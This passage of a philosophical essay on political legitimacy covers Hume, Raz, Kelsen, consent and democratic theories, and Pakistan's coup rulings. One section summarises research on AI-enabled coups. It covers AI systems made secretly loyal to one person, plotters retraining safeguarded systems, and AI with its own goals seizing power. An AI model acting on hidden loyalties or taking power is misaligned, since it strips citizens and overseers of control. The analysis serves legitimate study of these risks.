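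Thacher also worries that the police might produce a belief in their legitimacy without deserving it. Garry McCarthy became head of the Chicago police in 2011, and recorded street stops roughly tripled in his first two years. He wanted officers to greet pedestrians respectfully and explain the reason for each stop, which he called "selling" the stop. McCarthy said that stops should be lawful, but his plan was mostly about how officers behaved during them. A courteous officer could convince a pedestrian that a stop was legitimate when there was no good reason for it. Surveys would then record more descriptive legitimacy, even though the police had no more right to stop people than before.

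### Whether a right to rule needs power

A government's right to rule may also depend on its having power. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that there is a strong case that a political authority cannot be legitimate unless it also has de facto authority. Much of the argument for government is that it can solve coordination problems, in which everyone does better if they all follow the same rule but nobody gains by following it alone. An authority that people ignore cannot solve these problems.

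Suppose the Norwegian cabinet in London had drawn up a fair scheme for rationing food in occupied Oslo. A shopkeeper who followed it while every other shop followed the German scheme would have helped nobody, and some families might have ended up with two rations and others with none. But the cabinet could direct much of the merchant fleet, because the crews obeyed it.

Raz's reason is weaker for directives whose value does not depend on how many people obey them. If the cabinet had forbidden officials to help the occupiers arrest people, one official's refusal could have saved a life even if all his colleagues ignored the order. Although he would have had a strong reason to refuse without any order, it is not obvious that the cabinet lost its right to give one just because few people would obey.

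In *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), Kelsen made a similar claim about legal validity. He argued that laws are valid only if the legal order as a whole is effective, though for the most part each single law need not be. A law against theft is still valid when a thief escapes, and can be valid even if people widely ignore it, but it may lapse if it stays ineffective for long enough. If people stop conforming to the legal order in general, all its laws lose their validity.

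On Kelsen's account, a law is valid because someone made it in the way a higher law prescribes. A judge's sentence gets its validity from a criminal statute, which gets its own from the constitution. The first constitution rests on what he called the basic norm, the assumption that people ought to do as the constitution's makers laid down. Jurists have to presuppose this norm to treat anything as law. So an authorised person's order is binding even if he, unlike Hart's gunman, has no power over the person he gives it to.

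Kelsen's condition does not depend on whether people believe in the government's right to rule. In *On Force, Effectiveness, and Law in Kelsen*, Rabanos (2025) argues that his theory makes coercion essential to the effectiveness of a legal order, and therefore to its existence. On her reading, coercion works more through the pressure people feel from knowing that organised violence exists than through actual punishment. A government that ruled by terror could therefore meet Kelsen's condition if enough people would carry out the terror.

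Even if Raz and Kelsen are right that a ruler needs some power to have a right to rule, it does not follow that power is enough. In Oslo in 1941, Terboven had effective power and the exiled cabinet did not, but this would show at most that nobody had legitimate authority there at the time. To show that Terboven had it, his defenders would need some further reason, and the length of the occupation alone would not be one.

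If a government must be effective to have the right to rule, then force can end that right, even though force cannot create it. An invader who stops a lawful government from functioning may end its right to rule without gaining any right himself.

### Two coups before Pakistan's Supreme Court

Pakistan's Supreme Court had to decide how far effective control of the country could establish legal authority. On 7 October 1958 President Iskander Mirza annulled the country's two-year-old constitution and proclaimed martial law. The court was about to hear the case of two men accused of murder. An official had referred them to a Council of Elders under a colonial-era regulation for the frontier districts, and the council had found them guilty. A High Court had set the verdict aside because the procedure violated the constitution's guarantee of equality, so the outcome depended on whether the constitution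 was still in force.

In *Pakistan v Dosso* (1958), the Supreme Court of Pakistan held that after a successful revolution, courts must judge new laws by the new order, not by the constitution it had replaced. Chief Justice Muhammad Munir relied on Kelsen, reasoning that a successful revolution is itself a fact that creates law. He gave judgment on 27 October, twenty days after President Iskander Mirza's coup. That night General Ayub Khan, whom Mirza had put in charge of martial law, forced Mirza out of office.

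Munir did have some support in Kelsen's text. Kelsen wrote that no jurist would say the old constitution survives a successful revolution. He thought jurists regard a new order as valid if people by and large conform to it. But he was describing what jurists assume once a new order works, and twenty days is very little time to find out whether it does. Whether a new order becomes effective also depends partly on whether officials, including judges, go along with it, so the court helped Mirza's coup succeed by declaring that it had.

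Ayub ruled until March 1969, when he called on the army commander, Yahya Khan, to take over. Under Ayub's own constitution of 1962, the Speaker of the National Assembly should have become acting president, with an election within 90 days. Instead Yahya proclaimed martial law and abrogated that constitution as well. He stepped down on 20 December 1971, after Pakistan lost the war in which its eastern half became Bangladesh. Asma Jilani, later a well-known human-rights lawyer under the name Asma Jahangir, went to court over her father's detention under one of Yahya's martial-law regulations.

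In the *Asma Jilani Case* in April 1972, the Supreme Court of Pakistan called the reasoning in *Dosso* "wholly unsustainable" and overruled it. The judges thought Munir had misapplied Kelsen and mistaken his theory for a generally accepted doctrine of jurisprudence. Munir had also relied on rules about when other countries recognise a state, which do not settle who may govern it under its own law. And a commander who proclaims martial law does not gain the power to abolish a constitution he has sworn to defend.

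Justice Yaqub Ali quoted Kelsen's own statement that effectiveness is a condition of validity but not the reason for it. He then turned to Bangladesh, which had its own courts and government services and recognition from many other states. He argued that if a victorious revolution were enough to make a government lawful, Pakistan's courts would have to accept Bangladesh's legal order, and he thought they plainly would not. He concluded that Yahya had governed in fact but never in law, and that a usurper should stand trial for treason as soon as "the coercive apparatus falls from the hands of the usurper".

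Yahya had been out of power for four months when the court said this. The judges also condoned some of what his government had done, to avoid throwing the country's affairs into chaos. General Zia-ul-Haq seized power in 1977, and the same court upheld his takeover that year on grounds of necessity, while he was still in office.

Rasool (2019) argues in *An Analysis of the Supreme Court of Pakistan's Application of Kelsen's Grundnorm* that Pakistan's courts have read Kelsen inconsistently, and welcomes their recent tendency to rely less on foreign theories and more on the country's 1973 constitution. The Supreme Court ruled much more firmly against usurpers once they had fallen from power, which suggests that the choice of theory was not the only problem.

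### When machines do the enforcing

Hume assumed that rulers have to act through other people, so a soldier's opinion matters because he can refuse. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within a day. If the hardliners could have attacked with weapons that work for anyone with the access codes, they would not have needed those officers to agree.

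Arendt wrote that no government had ever relied on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. But she thought robot soldiers could change this by letting one man with a push button destroy anyone he pleased.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, examine this possibility in detail. They consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. At present, they point out, even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to carry out policy. If AI systems could do this work and were loyal to one person, that person would no longer need the soldiers or civil servants.

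They describe two other dangers. Someone could secretly make AI systems loyal to himself before the army or government adopts them, or a few people could keep the most useful systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup. The authors think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

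A secret loyalty would be an especially serious problem for Hume's argument. Officers might be entirely devoted to the constitution and believe that their machines would uphold it, but their opinion would protect nobody once the machines acted on someone else's orders.

A ruler would probably not stop depending on people all at once. People would still have to repair the machines, run the power stations and grow food, and a general strike could hurt a ruler even if his army never disobeyed. But Hume's remark about the Mamluks suggests that the size of the group a ruler needs to control everyone else matters most. A Roman emperor needed thousands of guards, while a ruler with an automated army might need only a few dozen engineers, who would be much easier to pay well and watch. He might not need any engineers if AI systems could also do their work.

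Developers could try to restore something like the soldier's refusal. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules and safeguards to stop AI systems from helping with coups. These measures would help only if the plotters could not retrain the systems or replace them with obedient ones, and the potential plotters who worry Davidson and colleagues include the people in charge of the training.

A commenter on the LessWrong summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out a risk for the plotters. Someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and cannot easily use humans to control it at the same time. If the systems had goals of their own, it might be very easy for them to take power themselves. The ruler would again depend on the cooperation of his guards, as Hume thought all rulers do, but the guards would now be machines. This gives a careful plotter a good reason to hesitate, but it will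 not stop one who is confident that the systems are loyal.

If the systems did stay loyal, the ruler would have force without needing de facto authority. His government might satisfy Kelsen's condition, because people would mostly do as it ordered, but that would give him no more right to rule than Terboven had. He would also have less reason to care whether anyone believed he had that right. Many authoritarian governments hold elections and keep courts open partly because their own officers and officials want to believe that they serve a lawful government. Even rigged elections and timid courts give people some standard to hold the government to, and a ruler who needed nobody's cooperation could abolish them.

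## What could give a ruler the right to rule

Philosophers have mostly based the right to rule on the agreement of the people ruled, the urgent need for government, fairness among those who share its benefits, or the equal standing of citizens. Each suggests an answer that Hart's tax inspector could give a taxpayer who asks what right she has to his money. She might say that he agreed to pay, that the country could not do without taxes, that his neighbours have paid theirs, or that he had a vote on the matter like everybody else. These answers would establish different rights. For instance, the country's need for taxes might show that she does no wrong in collecting the money, but not that he does wrong by hiding it.

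### Consent

Locke thought that only consent could give a ruler the right to rule. People are by nature free and equal, he wrote in the *Second Treatise of Government*, and nobody can come under another's political power "without his own consent". Consent is much like a promise, which is the clearest way to acquire a new duty. But a person who consents to a government also gives it the power to create further duties for her. In Locke's account the majority then decides for everyone, because an agreement that bound its members only when they liked the result would not be an agreement. Consent has limits, since nobody can authorise a government to enslave her. Within those limits, real consent would establish authority under all three concepts, and on Locke's account citizens would owe their obedience to one another.

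But few people have ever expressly consented to be governed. A naturalised citizen may swear an oath, but most people are simply born in a country, and Locke insisted that a father's promise cannot bind his son. He thought that people consent one at a time as they come of age, so nobody notices, and that many consent only tacitly. In his view, anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or travels on its highways tacitly consents to its laws.

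This notion of consent is very broad, but Locke claimed less for it than people often suppose. Tacit consent lasts only as long as the person stays or keeps the land, and it does not make him a member of the society. Only an express promise does that. A foreigner who lives his whole life under a government must obey it without ever becoming its subject. Someone born there who has never promised anything seems to be in much the same position.

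Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* that a poor peasant has no free choice to leave his country when he knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages. He wrote that we might as well say a man consents to a captain's rule by staying on a ship, "though he was carried on board while asleep" and would drown if he left.

If the passenger woke up and promised to obey the captain, his fear of drowning would not by itself release him from the promise, just as the frightened patient still owes her surgeon the fee. Hume's example is a stronger objection to the idea that the passenger has promised anything by not jumping overboard.

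Hume also imagined a usurper who drives out the lawful king and keeps such tight control for ten or twelve years that nobody dares to complain. His subjects hate him, but they stay. If staying counts as consent, they have consented to the usurper just as they once consented to the king. The people of Oslo stayed under Terboven too. Because people stay under both lawful rulers and usurpers, their staying cannot show which kind of ruler they have.

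Simmons defends Locke's principle but agrees that living in a country is not consent. He accepts that silence can be consent, as when the chairman of a board proposes a meeting and asks whether anyone objects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on authority, he requires that everyone understand that silence will count as consent, know when and how to object, and be able to object fairly easily and without ruinous consequences. States hardly ever ask residents whether they object, and anyone who does object has to emigrate.

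In the legal scholar Lea Brilmayer's variation on the boardroom example, a window washer swings in and proposes the same meeting. The board's silence would not count as consent, because he has no standing to make proposals. A state that tells people to obey or leave likewise assumes that it already has authority over the territory. People with no government could still accept a stranger's proposal by staying silent, so the example does not show that consent always needs a prior authority. But according to Hume, almost all governments began in conquest or usurpation instead.

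Hume's last objection is that consent is an unnecessary step in the argument for obeying government. Locke's followers say that people should obey because they should keep their word. Hume replies that people should keep their word because society could not manage without promises. But society could not manage without government either, so the promise adds nothing. Hume granted that consent, where it exists, is "the best and most sacred" foundation for a government, but he thought it so rare that there must be another. A consent theorist can answer that promises do add something, because they leave each person to decide who may rule her, while Hume's appeal to the needs of society takes that decision away.

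### Urgent public ends

Buchanan calls the demand for consent "utopian in the worst sense", because politics is largely about how people can get along when they do not all agree. Someone could also withhold consent from a perfectly just state out of spite, or to enjoy its protection without paying for it. Functional accounts avoid this problem by basing the right to rule on what a government does. On these accounts, some ends are so urgent that people must help secure them whether they want to or not, and a government may rule because nobody could secure those ends without it.

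Christopher Wellman's version begins with people's duty to save others from serious danger when they can do so without much sacrifice. Forcing them to fulfill this duty does not wrong them. Without a state, everyone would be in serious danger. A state therefore violates nobody's rights by forcing each person to help protect the others, as long as the burden is not too great.

Buchanan objects that Wellman's argument either proves too little or assumes too much. If the danger is only physical, the argument justifies a state that stops people from killing one another but does not require that state to protect religious freedom or any other right. If Wellman counts every human rights violation as a danger, he can no longer rely on the simple idea that we should rescue someone drowning in a pond.

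Buchanan starts from human rights. He imagines a person who could prevent a murder just by signalling to a nearby policeman but does not bother. Such a person could hardly claim to regard the victim as an equal. So equal regard requires people to help protect one another's basic rights as well as not violate them. Protecting everyone's rights requires institutions that make and enforce laws, and no one has a right not to be made to do what this basic kind of justice requires. Buchanan concludes that a government is justified in ruling if it does a credible job of protecting basic human rights, respects those rights in doing so, and did not take power by wrongly deposing a legitimate government.

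The argument establishes a liberty to rule, but Simmons thinks it does not establish even that over people who want no part in the state. He compares the state to a business, which may be efficient, generous and good to its willing customers without gaining any right to bill people who never wanted its services.

Simmons makes the same point about whole populations with his annexation case. In a version adapted to Norway, Sweden annexes the country without firing a shot and then protects Norwegians' rights exactly as well as their own government does now. If a government's right to rule came only from the ends it serves, Sweden would have as good a right to rule Norway as the Norwegian government has today, which is very hard to believe. Simmons concludes that Sweden would lack the Norwegians' consent.

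Functionalists can reply that real annexations almost always bring violence and injustice, and that people recoil from the example because they are thinking of those. That probably explains part of the reaction, but even without violence or injustice, Sweden still seems to have no right to govern Oslo. Buchanan's rule against usurpers gives a better answer, because Sweden would have displaced a legitimate government. Yet that rule concerns how a government came to power, not how well it serves anyone, so accepting it means conceding that serving urgent ends is not enough to give a ruler the right to rule. The rule is also hard to apply over long periods. If Hume is right about how most governments began, anyone applying it has to decide when the descendants of usurpers stop being usurpers.

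The political philosopher Anna Stilz agrees with Simmons about the annexation but not about consent. She thinks people have an interest in living under institutions that in some way reflect their own judgements and priorities. Without this, large parts of their lives can seem "hostile, threatening, and completely beyond one's grasp". A government therefore needs its people to affirm that they belong to the political community and to accept its basic procedures and values, though they need not promise anything or agree with every law. Elections are not enough, because even if Sweden gave every Norwegian a vote, Swedes would outnumber them by almost two to one.

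Stilz also wants to prevent a few unreasonable people from denying a just state its legitimacy. She holds that a state may override dissenters who reject basic justice or refuse to recognise a duty to cooperate in a legitimate state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that affirmation may then make no difference, except perhaps as a tie-breaker between two equally good governments, if people can reasonably withhold it only when the functional case for their government fails.

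As a tie-breaker, affirmation would still settle the annexation case, because Sweden governs exactly as well as Norway did. The case would be harder if Sweden governed slightly better. Most people would probably still side with the Norwegians, so Stilz needs affirmation to count for more than a tie-breaker. She would then have to accept that people may sometimes choose a somewhat worse government because it is theirs.

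### From a permission to a duty

Even if the inspector is permitted to collect the tax, the taxpayer might have no duty to pay it. Some functionalists argue that he has one, because everyone has a duty to support just institutions. Simmons objects that such a duty does not bind a person to any particular state. A Norwegian's taxes would support a just institution, but so would a donation to a needier just state. Amnesty International does admirable work, but it cannot demand dues from people who never joined.

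Jeremy Waldron and others reply that people can achieve some ends only by acting together, which usually takes a central institution to coordinate them. If the end is urgent enough, everyone has a duty to comply with the institution that does this. Functionalists in the tradition of Immanuel Kant add that a state partly settles what justice requires. Two neighbours in Bergen who both claim a strip of land need one set of rules to treat each other justly, and the rules in force there are Norway's. They cannot treat each other justly by following Danish property law instead, however good it is, or by giving money to Amnesty.

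This is a good answer for property, contracts and traffic. It is less convincing for a tax that relieves poverty, because the taxpayer could give the money to poor people directly. Simmons also argues that a state does not need everybody, since it could protect its willing citizens and leave the few unwilling ones alone, provided they respected other people's rights. If so many people opted out that the state could not survive, he thinks this would show only that it had no right to survive by force. Few functionalists would accept that, since the people who still wanted the state's protection would lose it.

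Wellman saw a different gap in the functional argument. One person's tax evasion makes no discernible difference to the state's ability to protect people, so the need for a state gives him little reason to pay. Wellman turned to a principle of fair play that Hart had proposed in 1955. When people restrict their own freedom by following rules for a common benefit, anyone who enjoys the benefit owes it to them to follow the rules as well. On this view, the inspector is collecting what the taxpayer owes to his neighbours, and they hold the claim-right, not the government.

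Robert Nozick tested the principle by imagining a neighbourhood whose residents take turns running a public address system that entertains everyone. One man has enjoyed listening from his window but never asked for the system. It seems absurd that he must give up a day to run it when his turn comes. Nozick concluded that people owe a fair share only if they have in some sense accepted the benefit, and citizens rarely accept the state's benefits in that way.

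Wellman and George Klosko reply that entertainment is a poor comparison. People can live well without a loudspeaker, but not without protection from violence. Anyone who gets a benefit that important owes a share of the cost, even if she never asked for it. This argument is plausible, but it supports only a limited duty. The duty would cover the police and the courts more easily than a subsidy for the opera. People would also owe little in the places Simmons mentions, such as dangerous inner-city areas or remote regions that the state largely ignores.

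A person's fair share also doesn't always match what the law requires. A rich man who uses a loophole may pay all the tax he legally owes but less than his fair share, and a poor woman may legally owe more than hers. Fair play therefore gives people a reason to contribute, but not quite a duty to obey the law.

Another difficult case is a woman who sends the money she owes in tax to Oxfam. She keeps none of it, so she is not an ordinary free rider. Her neighbours could still object on grounds of equality, because she has decided alone how to spend money that the rest of them must leave to a common decision.

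### Equal say

People who share a country need common rules about property, schools and much else, but they disagree about what those rules should be, so they cannot all get their way. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that the way to treat everyone as an equal is to give each person an equal say. In his view, a citizen who ignores the result of a vote because she disagrees with it puts her own judgement above everyone else's and treats them as inferiors.

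The resulting duty is content-independent. On Christiano's account it is also pre-emptive, since the citizen must defer to the majority even when she thinks it is wrong. She owes this obedience to other people. Democratic equality would therefore establish a full claim-right to rule, but the right belongs to the citizens together, acting through the assembly they elect. Ministries and courts have authority mainly as instruments for carrying out the assembly's decisions and keeping them within limits.

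Other democratic theorists, including Niko Kolodny, start from the idea that people have equal status. On such a view, rule by even the wisest and kindest king is objectionable because everyone else ranks below him. Democratic authority also ends where a law destroys the equality it rests on, so if a majority votes to take the vote away from a minority, the minority has no duty to obey.

It is not obvious why an equal vote should matter more than other kinds of justice. A citizen may be convinced, perhaps correctly, that a tax passed by the majority cheats the poor. Christiano answers that justice must be visible as well as real. People disagree about which taxes are fair, and all of them are fallible and biased, so an equal vote can show everyone that the state treats them as equals in a way that no tax could. Critics such as Richard Arneson doubt that visibility matters this much, since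 people could have a visibly equal vote and still suffer under unjust laws. For ordinary disputes about tax, Christiano's argument seems stronger, because a citizen who overrides the vote can offer the others only her confidence that she is right, and they are confident in their own views too.

Buchanan raises another difficulty in deciding what citizens need an equal say about. Even in a democracy, judges and police officers have powers that other people lack. Democratic theorists usually answer that citizens need an equal say only in choosing who governs and in settling the most basic laws or aims. But the means can matter as much as the aims. For example, a government elected to reduce crime might hire youth workers or build prisons. Buchanan knows of no theory that has fully solved this problem. He still thinks that where a country has the institutions for democratic authorisation, a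 government without that authorisation is not legitimate, even if it protects human rights well.

### If no state has the full right

Simmons finds no adequate substitute for consent, and concludes that no existing state is legitimate with respect to even a majority of its subjects. He judges legitimacy separately for each person, so a state might have the full right to rule an immigrant who freely swore allegiance to it, but not her native-born neighbour who never did. Robert Paul Wolff's anarchism rests instead on a duty to judge for oneself.

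Simmons denies that his view makes the tax inspector a gunman, because he distinguishes how good a state is from what rights it has over a particular person. Some states do so much good that people have moral reasons to support them, and people should not undermine a decent state even if they owe it no obedience. States also violate rights to very different degrees. Ordinary moral duties, such as the duty not to murder, still apply.

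A state can be justified in a particular act even if it has no right to rule and it would be better if the state did not exist. Simmons holds that the Nazi government was justified in punishing rapists, because anyone would have been justified in punishing them. Hart's gunman has no such justification, because nobody may rob a bank clerk.

Taxation is harder to justify than punishment, because a private person may stop a rapist but may not then bill her neighbours for it. The reason that justifies a state in punishing rapists therefore does not justify it in collecting taxes. Simmons can say that people often ought to give money to a decent state because of the good it does. But he also says that every illegitimate state does wrong by seizing a monopoly on force, so a tax inspector who makes unwilling people pay apparently still wrongs them, though less than a robber would. Anyone who finds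 this conclusion incredible has a reason to doubt that legitimacy requires consent, though someone who finds it only uncomfortable can accept Simmons's view and still pay taxes.

### A justification that power did not produce

The English philosopher Bernard Williams objected to treating politics as the application of moral principles that philosophers have worked out beforehand. He began with what he called the first political question, how to secure order, safety and the conditions for cooperation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on political legitimacy explains, he thought that to be legitimate, a state must secure these goods and must also justify how it provides them. Williams called this second requirement the basic legitimation demand, and he thought that a state owes this justification to each person it rules.

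Williams's example of people to whom nobody offered a justification was the helots, a subject population whom the Spartans forced to work their land and openly treated as enemies. He thought this was closer to a war inside a country than to government.

He added that a justification does not count if people accept it only because of the power it is supposed to justify. If the German occupation of Norway had lasted sixty years, and every school had taught children that Germany had a right to rule them, most Norwegians might have agreed by 2000, but the occupiers would have produced that agreement. Stilz's account needs the same safeguard, since a state could also teach its people to affirm it.

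Every state teaches children to think fairly well of it, so a strict version of the test might disqualify Denmark as well as dictatorships. Under a more reasonable version, a justification counts if people would still accept it once they understood how they had come to accept it. Most Danes probably would. This leaves many doubtful cases, but Williams thought that legitimacy was a matter of degree.

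Critics also question whether Williams's demand is as independent of morality as he and his followers believe. Jonathan Leader Maynard and Alex Worsnip doubt that there is a distinct kind of political norm to support it. Even if the demand is a moral one, it would still distinguish governing people from merely dominating them. A state that met it might have a liberty to rule, but Williams's argument does not show that anyone would have a duty to obey.

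### What a new claimant would have to show

These accounts could also apply to non-human rulers. In *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use theories of legitimacy to assess algorithmic systems, including PredPol, which predicts where crimes are likely so that police can patrol there. They argue that even genuine public support cannot legitimise a decision that is harmful enough or that damages democracy itself. They also think good decisions are not enough, partly because the evidence in politics seldom shows which decision is best. If they are right, neither winning a referendum nor having a good record would by itself give a new ruler the right to rule.

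A general, a company or an AI system that claimed a right to rule would have to show different things under each account, and would gain different rights if it succeeded. The democratic account is the least favourable to them, because under it the right to rule stays with the citizens and a ruler can only exercise it on their behalf.

| Basis of the right | What the claimant would have to show | What would follow |
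|---|---|---|
| Consent | Each person freely agreed to its rule, knew what the agreement covered, and could have refused at a bearable cost | All three kinds of authority, but only over the people who agreed |
| Urgent public ends | People need a ruler to secure something as important as basic rights, and this one secures it, respects those rights and did not displace a legitimate government | A liberty to rule and, if Waldron is right, a power to impose duties where people must coordinate |
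| Public ends with affirmation (Stilz) | It meets the functional requirements, and its people, apart from those who reject basic justice, affirm the political community and its procedures | A liberty to rule |
| Fair play | People already bear the cost of following its rules, the benefits are indispensable and reach everyone who must contribute, and the rules divide the burden fairly | A duty to contribute a fair share, which people owe to one another |
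| Democratic equality | Citizens have an equal say in who rules and in the basic laws, and the laws preserve that equality | A claim-right that belongs to the citizens, not to the ruler |
| Basic legitimation demand (Williams) | It provides order and safety, and can offer each subject a justification whose acceptance does not depend on its own power | At most a liberty to rule |

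## Whether better judgement gives a right to rule

A ruler might also claim the right to rule because it judges better than the people it rules. Plato wanted philosophers to be kings for this reason, and someone could make the same case for an AI system that wrote better laws than any parliament. This is the most promising way to argue that ability gives authority, because good judgement gives people a reason to trust a ruler instead of just fearing its force.

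### Wolff's duty to judge for oneself

Under Robert Paul Wolff's anarchism, greater wisdom gives no one a right to rule. *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy* (Wolff, 1970) argues that because people can choose how to act and reason about their choices, they have a continuing duty to work out what they ought to do. They may learn from others only by checking the reasoning themselves, as a mathematician checks another's proof, and not by taking moral instruction on trust, as people take an explorer's account of a place they cannot see for themselves.

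Wolff defines obeying as doing what someone says because he says it. A person who obeys has stopped trying to determine what he ought to do, although he remains responsible for what he does. If everyone has a duty to keep trying, then no state has a right to be obeyed, however wise its rulers are. Wolff accepts that people can still have good reasons to follow orders. On a sinking ship, he would probably follow the captain's orders about the lifeboats, because everyone else is following them and confusion would be dangerous. But he would do the same if a passenger had started giving orders and people had listened, so he does not think he is obeying the captain.

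Another of Wolff's examples weakens his case. He says that when he puts himself in his doctor's hands, he commits to whatever treatment the doctor prescribes. He grants that giving up some autonomy in this way is reasonable, and even wonders whether it is ever reasonable not to in a world full of technical expertise. Yet he also calls autonomy people's "primary obligation". A patient who checks a surgeon's record and then follows his instructions seems to have taken responsibility for her health. If so, the duty to judge for oneself may sometimes require a person to conclude that someone else should decide.

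### Raz's service conception

Joseph Raz built his "service conception" of authority on this thought. It holds that an authority's job is to help people do what they already have reason to do. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, illustrates it with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. The theory has four parts.

Under the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to its subjects and bear on what it tells them to do. The club's members already have reasons to want a safe and well-run marina, and the board should decide on those grounds. It may sometimes consider its own administrative needs, as long as it acts mainly on the members' reasons.

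According to the normal justification thesis, the usual way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second person is likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to her by accepting the first person's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The board has authority over a member if she would do more for the marina by following the board's rules than by making up her own.

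According to the pre-emption thesis, the board's ban replaces the reasons the board was supposed to consider. For Raz, a binding directive gives a member a reason to do as it says and a second-order reason not to act on certain competing reasons. She may still think the ban is silly and campaign against it. But the board has already taken into account how much children enjoy water slides, so if she treated their enjoyment as a reason to ignore the ban, she would be counting it twice. The ban's scope is limited, though, so she should still throw an inflatable slide to a drowning child.

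Raz later added an independence condition, set out in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). Under this condition, an authority can bind people only on matters where acting for the right reasons is more important than deciding for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of government psychologists who could choose better friends for a man called Alf than he would choose himself. Even if their choices were excellent, it would be better for Alf to choose his own friends.

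This theory can be used to answer Wolff in two ways. The first is to accept that people have a duty to judge for themselves, and argue that they can fulfil it by judging whom to follow. This works only for people who have made that judgement. The second is to deny the duty, on the grounds that what matters is that people act as they have reason to, even if only the authority knows what the reasons are. On this version an authority can bind people who have never thought about the matter, but the argument will not persuade anyone who, like Wolff, starts from a duty to judge for oneself.

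The theory also justifies much less authority than states claim. A government may have authority over most people about which medicines are safe, but Raz thought it might have none over an expert pharmacologist. A law could therefore bind one neighbour and not another. He thought governments had their best claim to authority in coordination, where courts and legislatures can often judge better than individuals when people need a common rule.

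### A farmer and a forecaster

A simple example shows why following a better judge can make sense. Suppose that a farmer has to decide each day whether to cut her hay or wait, and that only one choice is right. She is right 70 per cent of the time. A weather forecaster is right 90 per cent of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently. These are the expected results over 100 decisions:

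| | Forecaster right | Forecaster wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer right | 63 | 7 |
| Farmer wrong | 27 | 3 |

They disagree 34 times, and the forecaster is right in 27 of those cases, or about 79 per cent. If the farmer always follows him, she will make the right choice 90 times. If she overrides him whenever they disagree, she will be right only 70 times, because she will do exactly what she would have done without him. Whatever the figures, someone who follows an adviser only when she already agrees with him gains nothing from the advice.

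The farmer would do even better if she could pick out the seven cases in which she is right and he is wrong. But disagreeing with him does not help her find them, since she disagrees with him in all 34. She should override him only on days when her own judgement is more than 90 per cent reliable, perhaps because she can see a storm coming that he has missed.

Critics of Raz have objected that it is irrational to ignore the facts of a particular case, and that people cannot tell when to make an exception without doing the thinking that the directive was meant to replace. Raz answered that people should look only for clear mistakes, which are not always large. If somebody adds up thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps by very little. An error of thousands may be impossible to detect without redoing the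 sum. Looking for clear mistakes takes little time, so it does not defeat the purpose of having an authority.

The example supports pre-emption less than it may seem to. If the farmer weighed the forecast and her own opinion by their accuracy, she would side with the forecaster every time anyway. But suppose she also has the opinion of a neighbour who is right 85 per cent of the time, again independently. In about 10 cases out of 100, the farmer and the neighbour will both disagree with the forecaster, and they will be right in about six of them. A farmer who weighs all three opinions will be right about 92 per cent of the time, slightly more often than one who lets the forecast replace the other two. Raz could reply that a good authority would have consulted the neighbour before deciding. Courts and legislatures often do consult others in this way, but a particular authority must have done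 so before its decisions can replace everyone else's opinions.

The figures have no bearing on whether the forecaster may rule the farmer. If she cuts her hay just before it rains, she has been foolish, but she has not wronged him, and he may not send men to stop her tractor. Everyone in the example also agrees on what the right choice is, because she wants dry hay. People have no such agreed standard for choosing between lower taxes and shorter hospital waits, and until they do, nobody can say how often a government chooses correctly.

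### Advice and orders

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall made a similar objection to Raz. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, quotes Darwall's example of a financial expert. Darwall has good reasons to save for his retirement, and he might do best simply to follow the expert's directives. That appears to satisfy the normal justification thesis. But though he may lose money if he ignores her, he isn't answerable to her for disobedience, and she has no standing to order him to follow her advice.

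Darwall told Marshall, in *From the Second Person*, that Raz fails to distinguish between whether it is desirable to treat someone as an authority and whether that person has authority. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), he calls the benefits of obedience "reasons of the wrong kind". A man offered a prize for believing that the earth is flat would have a reason to want that belief, but the prize would not be evidence that the earth is flat. Likewise, on Darwall's view, a better pension is a reason to do as the expert says but does not show that she has a right to be obeyed.

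The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this argument is too quick. For Raz, a duty is a pre-emptive reason that applies to a person whatever she wants. If following an authority gives her such a reason, she really has a duty and is not just acting as if she had one. The dispute is therefore partly about what duties are. Darwall thinks a duty always involves being accountable to someone who can demand that one fulfil it, while Raz thinks a person can have a duty to follow a directive without owing it to anybody. Even if Raz is right, his theory gives an authority only a normative power, not a claim-right to rule.

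Raz also agreed with Darwall that the financial expert has no practical authority. Once she has named the best fund, a client who trusts her also knows which is best, so she no longer knows better than he does what he should do. Raz concluded that an instruction does not satisfy the normal justification thesis if the only reason to think it correct is that it expresses an expert's opinion. An authority's directive has to do something more, such as solve a coordination problem or draw a precise line where the right boundary was vague. A law requiring people to drive on the left solves a coordination problem, because neither side of the road is the right one until there is a rule.

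McBride reads this reply as an explanation of Raz's theory, not a retreat from it. Either way, it greatly limits what better judgement can establish, since knowing more than others by itself makes someone only a theoretical authority. The reply may exclude too much. When a health ministry bans a dangerous slimming pill, the ban mostly expresses an expert opinion about what is good for the people who might take it. On Raz's reasoning, anyone who trusts the ministry now knows the pill is dangerous, and it is unclear why she also has a duty to obey the ban. Readers who dislike laws that protect people from themselves may find that acceptable, but Raz did not share their view of government.

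Thomas Christiano raised a more serious problem for the normal justification thesis, using an example adapted from Bernard Williams. The Nazis offer a job running a chemical weapons factory to George, who opposes both the regime and the weapons. George accepts because he would be worse at the job than anyone else they could appoint, so production will be slower. He complies better with his own reasons for hindering the Nazis if he follows their orders as best he can than if he refuses. The thesis therefore seems to imply that the Nazis have authority over him, which is very hard to believe.

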